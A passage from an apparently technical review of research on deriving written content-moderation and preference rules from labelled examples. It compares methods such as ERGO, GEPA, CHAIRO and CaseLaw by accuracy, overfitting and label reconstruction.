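ERGO's results on Ethos were unusually consistent from run to run. GEPA accepted only one of 124 attempted revisions on Ethos. One likely reason is that GEPA works best with detailed feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a human grader's explanation, and a moderation label shows only that the decision was wrong.

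The two systems' guidelines also led to different mistakes. In most runs with GEPA's guidelines, the model flagged "Every time that blonde lady talks I lose twenty brain cells", which the labelers had not considered hate speech. With ERGO's rules, it classified the comment correctly. It also correctly decided that an obscene message telling someone to kill themselves was not hate speech, because the message did not attack anyone's identity. A platform would still want to remove that message, so it would need a separate rule on harassment or self-harm.

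GEPA's guidelines worked better on gendered slurs, some of which the model missed under ERGO's rules. Cui and colleagues do not report precision and recall for hate speech alone, but they report recall averaged equally over the two labels. This was 87.5% for ERGO, slightly below its accuracy, and 87.7% for GEPA, slightly above its accuracy. If harmless comments are the majority of the test set, the model misclassified a larger share of hateful comments than of harmless ones under ERGO's rules, and the reverse under GEPA's. Readers cannot infer this from the one-point difference in accuracy alone.

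### No overall winner across eight datasets

The other seven datasets in Cui and colleagues' study cover tasks such as sorting questions, news posts and requests to a voice assistant. Averaged over all eight datasets, ERGO, GEPA, DSPy and demonstrations do not differ significantly. ERGO did best where a single distinction explained many of the errors.

The clearest example is TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types, including "human beings" and "entities". Questions about companies and other organisations belong under "human beings", a convention that the label names do not suggest. In one run, the classifying model put a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". ERGO's rule writer inferred the convention from this one mistake, and the resulting rule corrected more than 25 test questions. ERGO scored 90.0% on TREC and GEPA scored 85.3%. Because the model's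 first answers went against the convention, the rule is good evidence that revision can record what the labelers did and not just the model's existing assumptions. Revision might also recover an equally consistent but unusual convention in a moderation policy, though a convention about companies is much easier to state than a threshold for hatred.

Demonstrations were better on tasks with many overlapping categories. On posts from 20 newsgroups, varied demonstrations scored 70.8% and ERGO 66.8%. ERGO's rules relied on keywords from small batches, and those keywords also appeared in posts from neighbouring groups. A platform with dozens of overlapping harm categories may well have the same problem.

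Tests of ERGO's components suggest that the rules matter less on average than the examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 86.2% when the rule writer could change only the examples and 85.4% when it could change only the rules. Neither result differed significantly from the full system's. On TREC, however, changing only the examples lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Repeated revision also added little on average, with accuracy of 85.2% after one round and 85.5% after ten.

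Cui and colleagues also compared ERGO with ProTeGi on the same test data. ERGO made less than a seventh as many model calls and was 1.2 points more accurate overall, though the two were practically equal on Ethos. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of showing correct cases.

### Passing rules from one model to another

A platform might use an expensive model to write guidelines once and a cheaper one to make millions of moderation decisions. To test this, Cui and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with prompts revised by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. Haiku's average accuracy rose from 74.1% with the starting prompt to 82.9% with Sonnet's revisions. With its own revisions, Haiku reached 82.4%, which was not significantly different from its accuracy with Sonnet's.

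Nearly all of this gain came from Ethos, where Haiku improved by 36.7 points, and TREC, where it improved by 34.7. On the other six datasets, its accuracy fell by an average of 0.15 points. The Ethos result is still useful, since Haiku reached 85.6% with Sonnet's guidelines. But both models come from Anthropic and may fill gaps in the wording in similar ways.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one made by another company, again on tasks that were not about harm. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

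The model that writes the rules needs a certain level of ability. When Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote and applied its own rules for Ethos, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 50.4%. Mistral Large 3 went from 54.8% to 83.4% with the same procedure.

### When every method disagrees with the label

On 162 test items (4.6% of the test data across the eight datasets), ERGO, GEPA and DSPy all gave the same answer in all five runs, and that answer differed from the label. Cui and colleagues reviewed these items and judged most to be clear labelling errors, for example where the label contradicted the text, and the rest to be ambiguous.

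Fifteen identical answers may be weaker evidence against a label than they appear, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all of them, using guidelines it had also helped to write. If the model strongly tends toward one answer on a point the guidelines do not address, every method will return that answer. This tendency could explain some of the 162 items.

TREC shows how a reviewer could mistake such a case for a labelling error. The label "human beings" on a question about a computer company seems to contradict the text to anyone who doesn't know the convention. ERGO happened to find the convention, but if both it and DSPy had missed it, some of those questions could have been among the 162, and a reviewer might have dismissed their labels as mistakes.

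Cui and colleagues removed the 162 items and found that ERGO still led GEPA by 0.3 points. They conclude that ERGO had learned real conventions rather than fitting noise in the labels. The check cannot support this conclusion because every method got these items wrong, so removing them could not change the difference in the number of correct answers.

A better check would be to have people who know the original labelling instructions label the items again without seeing either answer. Running the guidelines on models from other companies would also help. Without such checks, a platform that deleted these labels to clean its data might replace its labellers' judgement with the model's.

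### How often optimisation fails

Cui and colleagues designed their study partly in response to a more pessimistic one, *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (2026). In it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six optimisation methods on four tasks, three times each, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 resulting prompts, 49% scored lower than an unoptimised prompt. The tasks included grading answers and summarising articles, but not classifying harm.

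The failures varied by task. On HelpSteer2, a grading task, all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, the best of them by 6.8 points. The task required a structured assessment in a specific data format, which Haiku could produce but did not use unless the prompt asked for it. Assuming every run on HelpSteer2 succeeded, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks made performance worse.

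This fits the results from Ethos quite well. Sonnet could already recognise hate speech, but the starting prompt gave it little idea of what to do, so revising the prompt could improve the results a lot. A platform that already has a competent written policy should expect much less improvement. TREC differs because the model needed a convention it did not know.

Zhang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against error-driven revision in particular. None of their six methods shows a model its errors and asks it to diagnose them, which ERGO, ProTeGi and GEPA all do. Each method also had only 20 training questions, although Zhang and colleagues reply that few practitioners have more.

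Zhang and colleagues propose a small test to run before optimising a prompt. A team generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts and compares the best with the plain prompt on 20 held-out questions. A gain of more than two points suggests that optimisation is worthwhile. The test correctly separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but the researchers derived it from those same four tasks. It would also need more examples for moderation, because when every decision is either right or wrong, one comment out of 20 counts for five points and a single lucky answer would pass the test.

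It is also unclear whether diagnosing errors improves on proposing many prompts and keeping the best. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a method that shows a model random labelled examples, but no errors, asks it for prompts and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. Over six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, this method matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61% with less than half as many test runs. GEPA scored six points higher on questions that require facts from several documents, while the simpler method did better at following precise instructions. Chen ran the comparison only once and used no moderation data.

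APE's version of the propose-and-select approach did badly on Ethos, but it chose from only five instructions. Its standard deviation of 11.5 points suggests that the result depended heavily on which five the model proposed. More proposals, each based on labelled comments, might have brought its score much closer to ERGO's.

### Overfitting to a small development set

Guidelines overfit when they fit the examples used to develop them better than they fit new content. This can happen during drafting, as when ProTeGi turned jailbreak detection into a search for child grooming. Pryzant and colleagues found that test scores peaked after about three rounds on all four datasets, and that further revision could make the prompts worse.

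Overfitting can also happen during selection, even if the rule writer never sees the validation examples. An accuracy of 88% measured on 100 comments has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points. Suppose ten versions of the guidelines are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently. The highest of the ten will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average, which is roughly five points of pure luck. With 20 comments it would be about 11 points. Real versions agree on most comments, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of comments.

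The experiments show inflation of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of up to 5.6 points between training and test scores for methods that revise repeatedly, and no gap for APE. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, DSPy's scores on samples of 35 items exceeded its test accuracy by up to 14 points. ERGO scores every version on the full validation set. If its 88.6% on Ethos is a validation figure, the drop to 88.1% on the test set was only 0.5 points.

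A revised rule can raise the overall score while making the model worse on a small group of cases. Suppose three of 100 validation comments contain gendered slurs. A rule that makes the model miss all three but corrects five false positives elsewhere raises accuracy by two points, so the loop keeps it. Including correct decisions in the rule writer's prompt does not help if the batch of 20 contains no such slurs. A team that cares about these cases has to collect enough of them and measure accuracy on them separately.

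In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) try to avoid overfitting by delaying the rewriting. They argue that editing a prompt after each small batch ties it too closely to particular examples. Their system first collects errors from several passes over the whole development set and sorts them into types. It ignores any type that occurs in only one problem and writes advice for the most frequent of the rest. On six reasoning benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, it averaged 69.1%, compared with 67.7% for GEPA, and used about a third as many tokens. In moderation, the system would write no rule for a serious harm that appears only once in the development set, a drawback it shares with minimum coverage requirements.

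### Refining guidelines that people wrote

All the systems so far began with a sentence or two, but Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, started from complete guidelines that experts had written for human annotators. The model's task was to mark entities such as diseases and chemicals in biomedical abstracts, not to judge harm. An answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the right words and gave them the right type.

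The method works on one kind of error at a time. A model annotates 10 development documents, and the system groups the model's disagreements with the experts by the type each chose. It takes the largest group and asks the model to compare those errors with similar cases that it got right. The model turns the difference into a single rule of the form IF a condition holds, THEN annotate in a certain way, EXCEPT in stated circumstances. The model then inserts the rule into the guidelines, with instructions not to change the outcome of the known correct cases.

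In one set of abstracts, GPT-5 kept overlooking conditions that appeared in lists, as in a description of a family with "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The new rule can be summarised as follows:

- **IF** a term for a clinical condition appears in a list of features,
- **THEN** mark every condition in the list as a disease class,
- **EXCEPT** where the term only modifies another noun, such as "gene", or is too general to count as a disease.

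After this revision, the model missed one disease class in the development documents instead of seven, but it produced some new false positives. The compulsory exception is meant to limit such side effects. ERGO's distinction between profanity and hate would have benefited from an exception for gendered slurs.

The loop stops when F1 on the development documents reaches a set target or when a revision fails to improve it, in which case the system discards that revision. Kim and colleagues then tested the final guidelines on 100 other documents, using three models and three datasets. The experts' original guidelines made the larger difference, raising F1 by 0.02 to 0.27 over a minimal prompt, while the automatic revisions typically added another 0.01 to 0.03. For GPT-5 on the dataset with the overlooked lists, F1 was 0.46 with the minimal prompt, 0.73 with the original guidelines and 0.76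 after revision.

Revision produced statistically significant gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three datasets. For GPT-5, the evidence was strongest on one dataset and borderline on another. For DeepSeek's model, the gains were positive but not significant. Five of the nine combinations of model and dataset went through only one round of revision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 10 documents may be too few, because common errors may not occur in them and because the stopping rule depends on small changes in an unstable score. A useful rule could fail to raise F1 on those documents by chance, and the loop would then discard it and stop.

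## Experiments that compare written rules with other uses of the same examples

A platform that has labelled examples can use them without writing rules, so a good score for a list of guidelines doesn't show that writing the list was worthwhile. The cleanest test would give one model the same examples, once as written rules and once in another form, and compare its decisions. Cui and colleagues came close to this with ERGO, whose rules beat random demonstrations on Ethos but not on average over eight datasets. Most other studies change the examples or the model as well as the form.

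### A new rule for every post

*CHAIRO* describes a system that trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write a rule before each decision. The training has three stages.

1. For each labelled post, a program finds the most similar posts in the training data. The small model writes an explanation of the label that cites them, and the researchers fine-tune it on these explanations. It can then come up with similar cases for a new post without looking anything up.
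2. The small model invents similar cases for each training post. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the post and the invented cases and writes a rule from what they have in common.
3. The larger model combines the rule, the cases and the correct label into a full explanation, and the researchers fine-tune the small model again on the result.

For each new post, the finished model writes a rule, some similar cases, an argument and a verdict, in that order. There is no fixed list of guidelines that a platform could read and approve in advance.

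The researchers tested the system on posts in six classes, including violence, gambling and harmless content. Its average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 89.2. A model fine-tuned on explanations without rules scored 83.9, and one fine-tuned with rules drawn from single posts scored 84.7. A version of the system that stopped after the first stage, using similar cases but no rules, scored 88.0, so adding the rules raised the score by 1.2 points.

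| | No written rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| No similar cases | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Similar cases | 88.0 | 89.2 |

In *CHAIRO*, the written rule adds 0.8 points without similar cases and 1.2 points with them, whereas similar cases add more than four points with or without the rule. Most of the 5.3-point gain that the paper attributes to explicit rules therefore comes from the similar cases. The 1.2 points may also partly reflect the second round of training. The paper gives one score for each version, and the models' output is somewhat random, so differences of about a point could be chance.

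The researchers also built a fixed pipeline that retrieves real labelled examples, has a separate model write rules from them and adds those rules to the prompt. It scored 86.9, which is 2.3 points below the full system. Both systems write rules, so this gap does not measure the value of rules.

The scores for individual categories in *CHAIRO* seem unreliable. The main results table gives the full system 71.5 for pornography and 98.6 for harmless posts, but gives the fixed pipeline 93.2 and 63.7. Different rows probably list the categories in different orders, because the two systems' six scores match fairly closely when sorted from lowest to highest. The version published at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, has the same figures. The averages are still usable because each is the unweighted mean of six scores, which doesn't depend on their order.

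A more serious limit is that the rules come partly from cases that the small model invented. The first stage trains this model on real labelled posts, so the invented cases probably reflect some of the labelers' decisions, but no labeler judged them. If the small model classifies discrimination differently from the labelers, its cases may reflect that difference, and the larger model may then write it down as a rule. An automatic check discards explanations whose category contradicts the label, but it doesn't catch explanations that reach the labelled category for the wrong reasons.

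On Aegis, another moderation dataset, the system averaged 68.0, compared with 61.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 54.7 for retrieval. That test did not include a version of the system with similar cases but no rules, so it cannot show what the rules contributed.

### Ratings of the rules and a test with another model

Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules without knowing which system had written each rule. In 85% of cases, they preferred the full system's rule to one that a model had written from a single post. They judged how relevant, complete and reliable the rules were, not whether the rules matched the labelers' reasons.

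The researchers also gave the rules to a model from outside the system. Its F1 was 75.1 with rules from single posts and 88.7 with the full system's rules, against a baseline of 74.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. The 88.7 is close to the system's own score of 89.2. The rules may work well for other models, but the outside model would also score about this high if it copied the verdicts of the system's own model.

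In the paper's own example, a post claims that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination, and the rule the system wrote for it begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination". A model that reads this rule could simply copy the answer from it. A better test would apply each rule to posts other than the one that prompted it.

### Adding past decisions to written rules

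Mazzoni and Failla measured what examples add to human-written rules. They used two models, Jev and Laya, which accept instructions in ordinary language but return a choice and a probability instead of text. The models had to decide whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. Each model worked first with the full list of rules, then with the same list plus the five most similar past decisions. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

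| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Past decisions helped Jev in every test, most of all on Facebook's policy, where it had to choose among 41 categories. Laya gained much less and got slightly worse in the large communities.

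When Jev had five similar past decisions, adding the written rules barely changed its score on Facebook's policy. It scored 50.9% with the decisions and the category names, and 50.8% when it also received the rules. When Mazzoni and Failla replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, it scored 52.5%.

The list of permitted answers can distort such comparisons. On the full Reddit test set, Jev scored 58.3% with past decisions alone and 53.6% when it also had the complete rules. But with past decisions alone, it could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved posts had broken. It named the correct rule for 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it also had the complete rules. Half of the test comments were harmless, so always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%.

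Similar examples can also make moderation worse. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten example posts for each of Bluesky's harm labels and ten safe posts. The models flagged too much when the harmful examples were those most similar to the post under review, and did better with typical examples of each label. This is probably because a harmless post then appeared beside dozens of harmful posts that resembled it. The five nearest decisions that Mazzoni and Failla used could include both harmful and harmless posts.

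Results from demonstrations also depend on chance. In *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, GPT-5-chat received 16 examples of each of six types of implicit hate, and its scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 across three random seeds. ERGO's results on Ethos varied far less from run to run, which is a practical reason to use written rules even where average accuracy is the same.

The labels matter as well as the texts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit promotions, removed the labels from 32 demonstrations, and a Mistral model then did worse than with no demonstrations. With fewer than 16 labelled examples, the model still relied heavily on the meanings it already associated with the label words. A model that writes rules from only a handful of examples may well rely on those meanings too.

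### Labelled cases that vote

CaseLaw, the voting system that Lu and colleagues built, labels posts using votes from similar cases, without generating or using written rules. A model called NoteCap first summarises each post in a fixed format that includes its topic, its main claim and the original phrases most likely to matter. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar of 40,000 labelled cases. Each retrieved case votes for its own label only if the new post meets that case's similarity threshold. A post that receives no votes goes to a human reviewer.

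On posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four risk levels, CaseLaw averaged 84.6% precision and 83.9% recall under the original policy. The next best method, a fine-tuned classifier that also retrieved examples, averaged 79.5% and 78.6%. A language model with similar examples in its prompt reached about 65%, and the same model reached about 50% when given policy information but no examples.

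CaseLaw's lead grew after the policy change, but that comparison was uneven because the model with examples in its prompt kept the old labels. The results under the original policy are fairer, though CaseLaw still had the advantage of NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues had trained on 100,000 annotated posts. On an equal mix of safe and unsafe posts, precision and recall averaged about 87% when they searched for similar cases using NoteCap and about 67% when they used the raw posts. Much of the system's success therefore comes from how it represents a post rather than from voting.

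Voting also needs a large and balanced library of examples. Average F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases in the library, compared with 83.8 with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3 and the lowest recall for any label was 51.4%. ERGO wrote its hate speech rules from 200 training comments, so a small platform could use that approach long before it had enough cases for voting.

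Moderators can explain a vote by showing the user the similar posts that decided the case, but unlike a rule, this doesn't explain what the posts have in common. Each case in the library has a written reason, which auditors can read but which doesn't affect the vote. The process still relied on written rules outside the classifier. The policy change consisted of four exemptions that experts wrote, including one for factual discussion of a single person that does not generalise about a gender, and the new labels followed from those exemptions.

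### Reinforcement learning on a few hundred labels

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is trained to favour the attempts that earn a higher reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three of Meta's moderation tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The model read a written policy and a piece of content, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, which earned a reward if it matched the label. Trained this way on a few hundred labelled examples, the model often matched or beat one fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

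On one task, Liu and colleagues reduced the training set from 677 examples to 61. They had the untrained model answer each example six times and kept only the examples where its answers varied. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

This selection removes 76 examples that the model got wrong every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that such examples add noise, and some of the labels may indeed be mistakes. But these are also the examples where the labelers departed most clearly from the model's prior. The selection could therefore remove an unusual convention, like the one about companies in TREC, from the training data without much effect on overall F1.

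Rewarding only the correct label also shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, by which point it hardly explained its verdicts. *CHAIRO* tried reinforcement learning too and reports that its model quickly learned shortcuts instead of applying rules.

Liu and colleagues responded by rewarding longer reasoning and having another model grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. On one task, F1 was 0.49 with a length reward but no rubric and 0.61 with both. The confidence intervals overlap (0.38 to 0.60 and 0.51 to 0.71), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

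Reinforcement learning adds to written guidelines more than it replaces them, because the policy stays in the prompt throughout and the rubric states further criteria in writing. Anything else the model learns from the labels is stored in its parameters, as in any trained classifier.

### Policies written without the labelers' examples

Guidelines written from examples should at least do better than guidelines written without them. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline written without examples, using a system called Deep Policy Research. Starting from a one-sentence definition of a harm category, a language model writes search queries, extracts rules from the web pages it finds, removes irrelevant rules and merges similar ones. It then sorts the remaining rules into sections and uses these to look for gaps, repeating the process three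 times.

Wu and colleagues tested the results on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using two small models that were not used to write the policy. The figures are F1 scores averaged over five harm categories.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six random labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
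| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

A one-sentence definition gave an F1 of 0.75 to 0.81, and web research added two to four points. On familiar categories like these, a model-written list could score about 0.8 even if it contained nothing specific to the labelers. The six examples, three harmful and three harmless, did worse than the definition. But they were chosen at random, which is a weak use of labelled data, so this result is little evidence about rules written from several hundred examples.

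Some of the web-based rules were strange. One stated that sexual messages often contain fewer first-person singular pronouns, a claim the system had taken from a student newspaper's report on sex offenders. The policy as a whole still improved the scores.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues took a policy written by experts for the advertising company Taboola and replaced one section at a time with a version based on web research. Across four sections, average F1 was 0.68 with the section removed, 0.75 with the web-based version and 0.85 with the experts' text. The web-based rules almost matched the experts' for exploitative advertisements (0.91 against 0.92) but were far behind for misleading financial claims (0.60 against 0.83), because that section depends on the company's own compliance wording and disclaimers.

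A company's own rules often contain precise limits that a web search is unlikely to find. Taboola's experts banned images of well-known people who had died in the last six months. The closest web-based rule was a general warning against exploiting dead celebrities for financial gain. A model writing rules from labelled advertisements might discover the six-month limit, provided the sample included cases on both sides of it and the model had the dates of death.

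Three senior reviewers also rated the web-based rules. They gave the finance rules the highest average score for usefulness within the company, 1.69 out of 2, even though those rules fell furthest short of the experts' rules in the classification test. The misrepresentation rules had the lowest rating, 0.97, but their F1 was within about 0.01 of that of the experts' rules. The reviewers' agreement on the finance rules was no better than chance, so those ratings are especially unreliable. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the 85% preference for the rules in *CHAIRO*, since people may like a rule that doesn't classify content well.

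### Which comparisons keep the examples and the model the same

Two of the comparisons below add written rules while keeping the labelled examples and the underlying model the same. In *CHAIRO* the rules added 1.2 points, but that comparison also involved extra training. Rules made almost no difference in Mazzoni and Failla's test on Facebook's policy, where people had written the rules. The other comparisons can help a platform choose between complete systems, but they don't isolate the effect of turning examples into rules.

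| Comparison | Same labelled examples? | Same underlying model? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHAIRO*, with and without the rule stage | Yes | Yes | Second round of training, with help from a larger model |
| Mazzoni and Failla, past decisions with and without rule text | Yes | Yes | People wrote the rules |
| Mazzoni and Failla, rules with and without past decisions | No, only one version has them | Yes | None |
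| Majumdar and colleagues, policy or examples | No, only one version has them | Yes | The policy did not come from the examples |
| Lu and colleagues, voting or examples in the prompt | Same library, but different labels after the policy change | No | NoteCap's 100,000 annotated posts |
| Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | No, hundreds against tens of thousands | Yes | Training method |
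| Wu and colleagues, web-based policy or six examples | No, only one version has them | Yes | The policy contains information from the web |

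## Tests of whether the written rules alone reproduce the labels

The reconstruction test checks whether a list of principles captures what the labels contain by asking a model to recover the labels from the list. Researchers give the model the list and the unlabelled examples, then count how often its decisions match the original labels. Because the prompt contains no labelled examples, a correct decision must come from the list, the model's prior or luck.

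Nearly all the published tests use people's choices between two chatbot responses, so guessing gets about half of the labels right.

### Four measures

Clifford and colleagues define two measures for a single principle P and two for the whole procedure. With n examples,

coverage(P) = (examples on which P votes) / n

accuracy(P) = (votes of P that match the label) / (all votes of P).

A principle that applies to 40 of 200 examples and matches the label on 30 of them has 20% coverage and 75% accuracy.

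Reconstruction accuracy is the share of final decisions that match the labels. If yᵢ is the hidden label of example i, and ŷᵢ(E) is the decision that combination step E reaches, then

RA(E) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Agreement ignores the labels and compares two combination steps, E and F, that use the same principles:

Agr(E, F) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = ŷᵢ(F)].

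Equal accuracy does not imply high agreement. Two steps that each get 65% of the pairs right could agree on as few as 30% of them.

### Labels made from known rules

Findeis and colleagues used three artificial datasets with known rules. The first covered preferences between ice cream flavours, between cats and dogs, and between a green and a blue T-shirt. The second followed rules that language models already favour, which were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third reversed every label in the second. Each dataset had 30 pairs of responses, ten per rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, wrote the lists of rules and applied them. As a baseline, the same model chose the "best" response without a list.

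| Rules behind the labels | Accuracy without a list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The lists carried information that the model did not already have. However, Findeis and colleagues scored them on the same 30 pairs they were generated from, so the results do not show how well the lists would work on new pairs.

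The paper gives the colour rule as "prefer green over blue", yet two of the five principles in the best list for that dataset favour blue. That list matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be almost impossible if the ten T-shirt labels favoured green. The labels almost certainly favoured blue, and the paper's description of them is probably wrong. If so, the rule writer recovered the preference in the labels rather than the one the researchers described.

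Accuracy on the matters of taste also rose with the number of principles, from 52% with one to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles could in theory express all three rules, but only if the pipeline selected exactly one for each.

### Labels that contradict the model's defaults

Findeis and colleagues then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs that people had judged. In each run, GPT-4o wrote a list from 65 pairs, and the researchers tested it on 65 others. They did this once with the human majority's choices and once with those choices reversed.

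| Labels | Classifying model | Accuracy without a list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without the list, so its 68.5% accuracy with the list is little evidence of the list's quality. On the reversed labels, which contradict the model's prior, the list raised its accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points.

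GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same lists and gained less than four points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached 59% and 60% with one of the reversed lists, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. All these models are old, and newer ones may follow reversed principles more reliably.

Reversing every label is also an easier test than it seems, because inverting GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the list achieved. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may make the model adopt an "opposite persona", which it also applies to pairs that the principles do not cover. A stricter test for moderation would reverse a single convention, such as the treatment of quoted slurs, and leave the other labels alone, so that adopting an opposite persona would not be enough to match them.

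Another check is to swap lists between groups of people. PRISM is a dataset of conversations, often on controversial subjects, rated by people from many countries. Findeis and colleagues wrote one list from 30 choices by people born in one region and another from 80 choices by people born in a second. Agreement with the first group's choices was 77% with its own list, 58% without a list and 50% with the other group's list. For the second group, the corresponding figures were 61%, 57% and 38%. The two lists evidently captured different preferences, although the researchers again tested each group's list on the same choices they had used to write it.

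### Harmlessness choices and an irrelevant list

Some of the preference data is closer to moderation. Anthropic collected pairs of replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and people chose the less harmful reply. Findeis and colleagues wrote lists of principles from 100 of these choices and tested them on 1,000 others. The model did better with the lists than without them, and all the lists included principles against promoting illegal actions.

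In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) added a control to measure how much of such a score comes from the list. They ran the same test but gave the classifying model an irrelevant list, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. They also revised the original pipeline, mainly by asking for more general principles and choosing the most typical one from each group.

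| Data | Original pipeline | Better of two revised pipelines | Irrelevant list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices from five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Choices with a clear gap in quality ratings | 71.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Human harmlessness choices | 60.7% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

On the human harmlessness choices, lists written from 1,000 examples scored 61%, only about four points above the irrelevant list. The model could therefore get most of the 11-point gain over guessing (50%) without them. The test had 500 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The scores may be low partly because the two replies in a pair often differ so little that people also struggle to infer which one was preferred.

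For the artificial choices, GPT-4o had rewritten rejected replies to follow one of five known principles, so Henneking and Beger could check whether a list that predicts the choices also resembles the true one. A model rated each list's similarity to the true list from 1 to 10. It gave the generated lists between 5.0 and 5.4 and the irrelevant list 2.2, but it gave the true list only 5.8 when comparing it with itself. Because this measure is so unreliable, 94% reconstruction accuracy is not good evidence that the pipeline found the original five principles.

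### Five ways to combine the same principles

In all these experiments, a language model read the whole list of principles and decided how to weigh them. Clifford and colleagues compared this with explicit procedures. They tested 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots) and six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

For each combination, a model wrote candidate principles with the original pipeline and recorded how each principle voted on every pair. A program then built a list of 30, repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. Five combination steps used these principles:

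- A language model read the list and chose a response.
- A majority vote counted the votes of all the applicable principles.
- A priority vote followed the applicable principle with the highest accuracy in training.
- A decision tree asked a learned series of questions about how particular principles voted.
- Boosted trees added up the results of many such trees.

| Combination step | Accuracy on test pairs | Agreement with the language model |
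|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% |

The language model and the majority vote disagreed on 27% of the pairs, even though they used the same principles. Their accuracies, a and b, and their agreement, g, also determine how often both were right:

(a + b + g − 1) / 2 = (0.645 + 0.607 + 0.734 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.49.

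Out of 100 pairs, the language model and the majority vote were both right on about 49 and both wrong on 24. Only the language model was right on 15, and only the majority vote on 11. The language model was right slightly more often when the two differed, but it was still often wrong.

Some of that advantage did not come from the principles. On AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 principles that DeepSeek's model wrote did not apply to any of the 128 test pairs. In training, most had been right every time they applied, but a typical one applied to only about two of the 520 pairs. With this list, the same model still matched 68% of the test labels, compared with 62% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues explain that a language model can use its own preferences to add missing criteria and settle conflicts. This improves the score but makes the list a worse explanation of it.

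The decision tree may have done worst because a tree must be very large to reproduce a majority vote over many principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints for d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 2¹⁴, or 16,384 endpoints. A tree needs only 2 × 29 + 1 = 59 endpoints to reproduce a priority vote over the same principles. A tree small enough for a person to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles and ignore the combined weight of the rest.

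Research on models that grade other models' answers has found a similar gap between written criteria and final verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a measure called schematic adherence. The grading model scores an answer on each criterion, f₁ to fₖ, and also gives an overall verdict, o. Researchers then fit the regression

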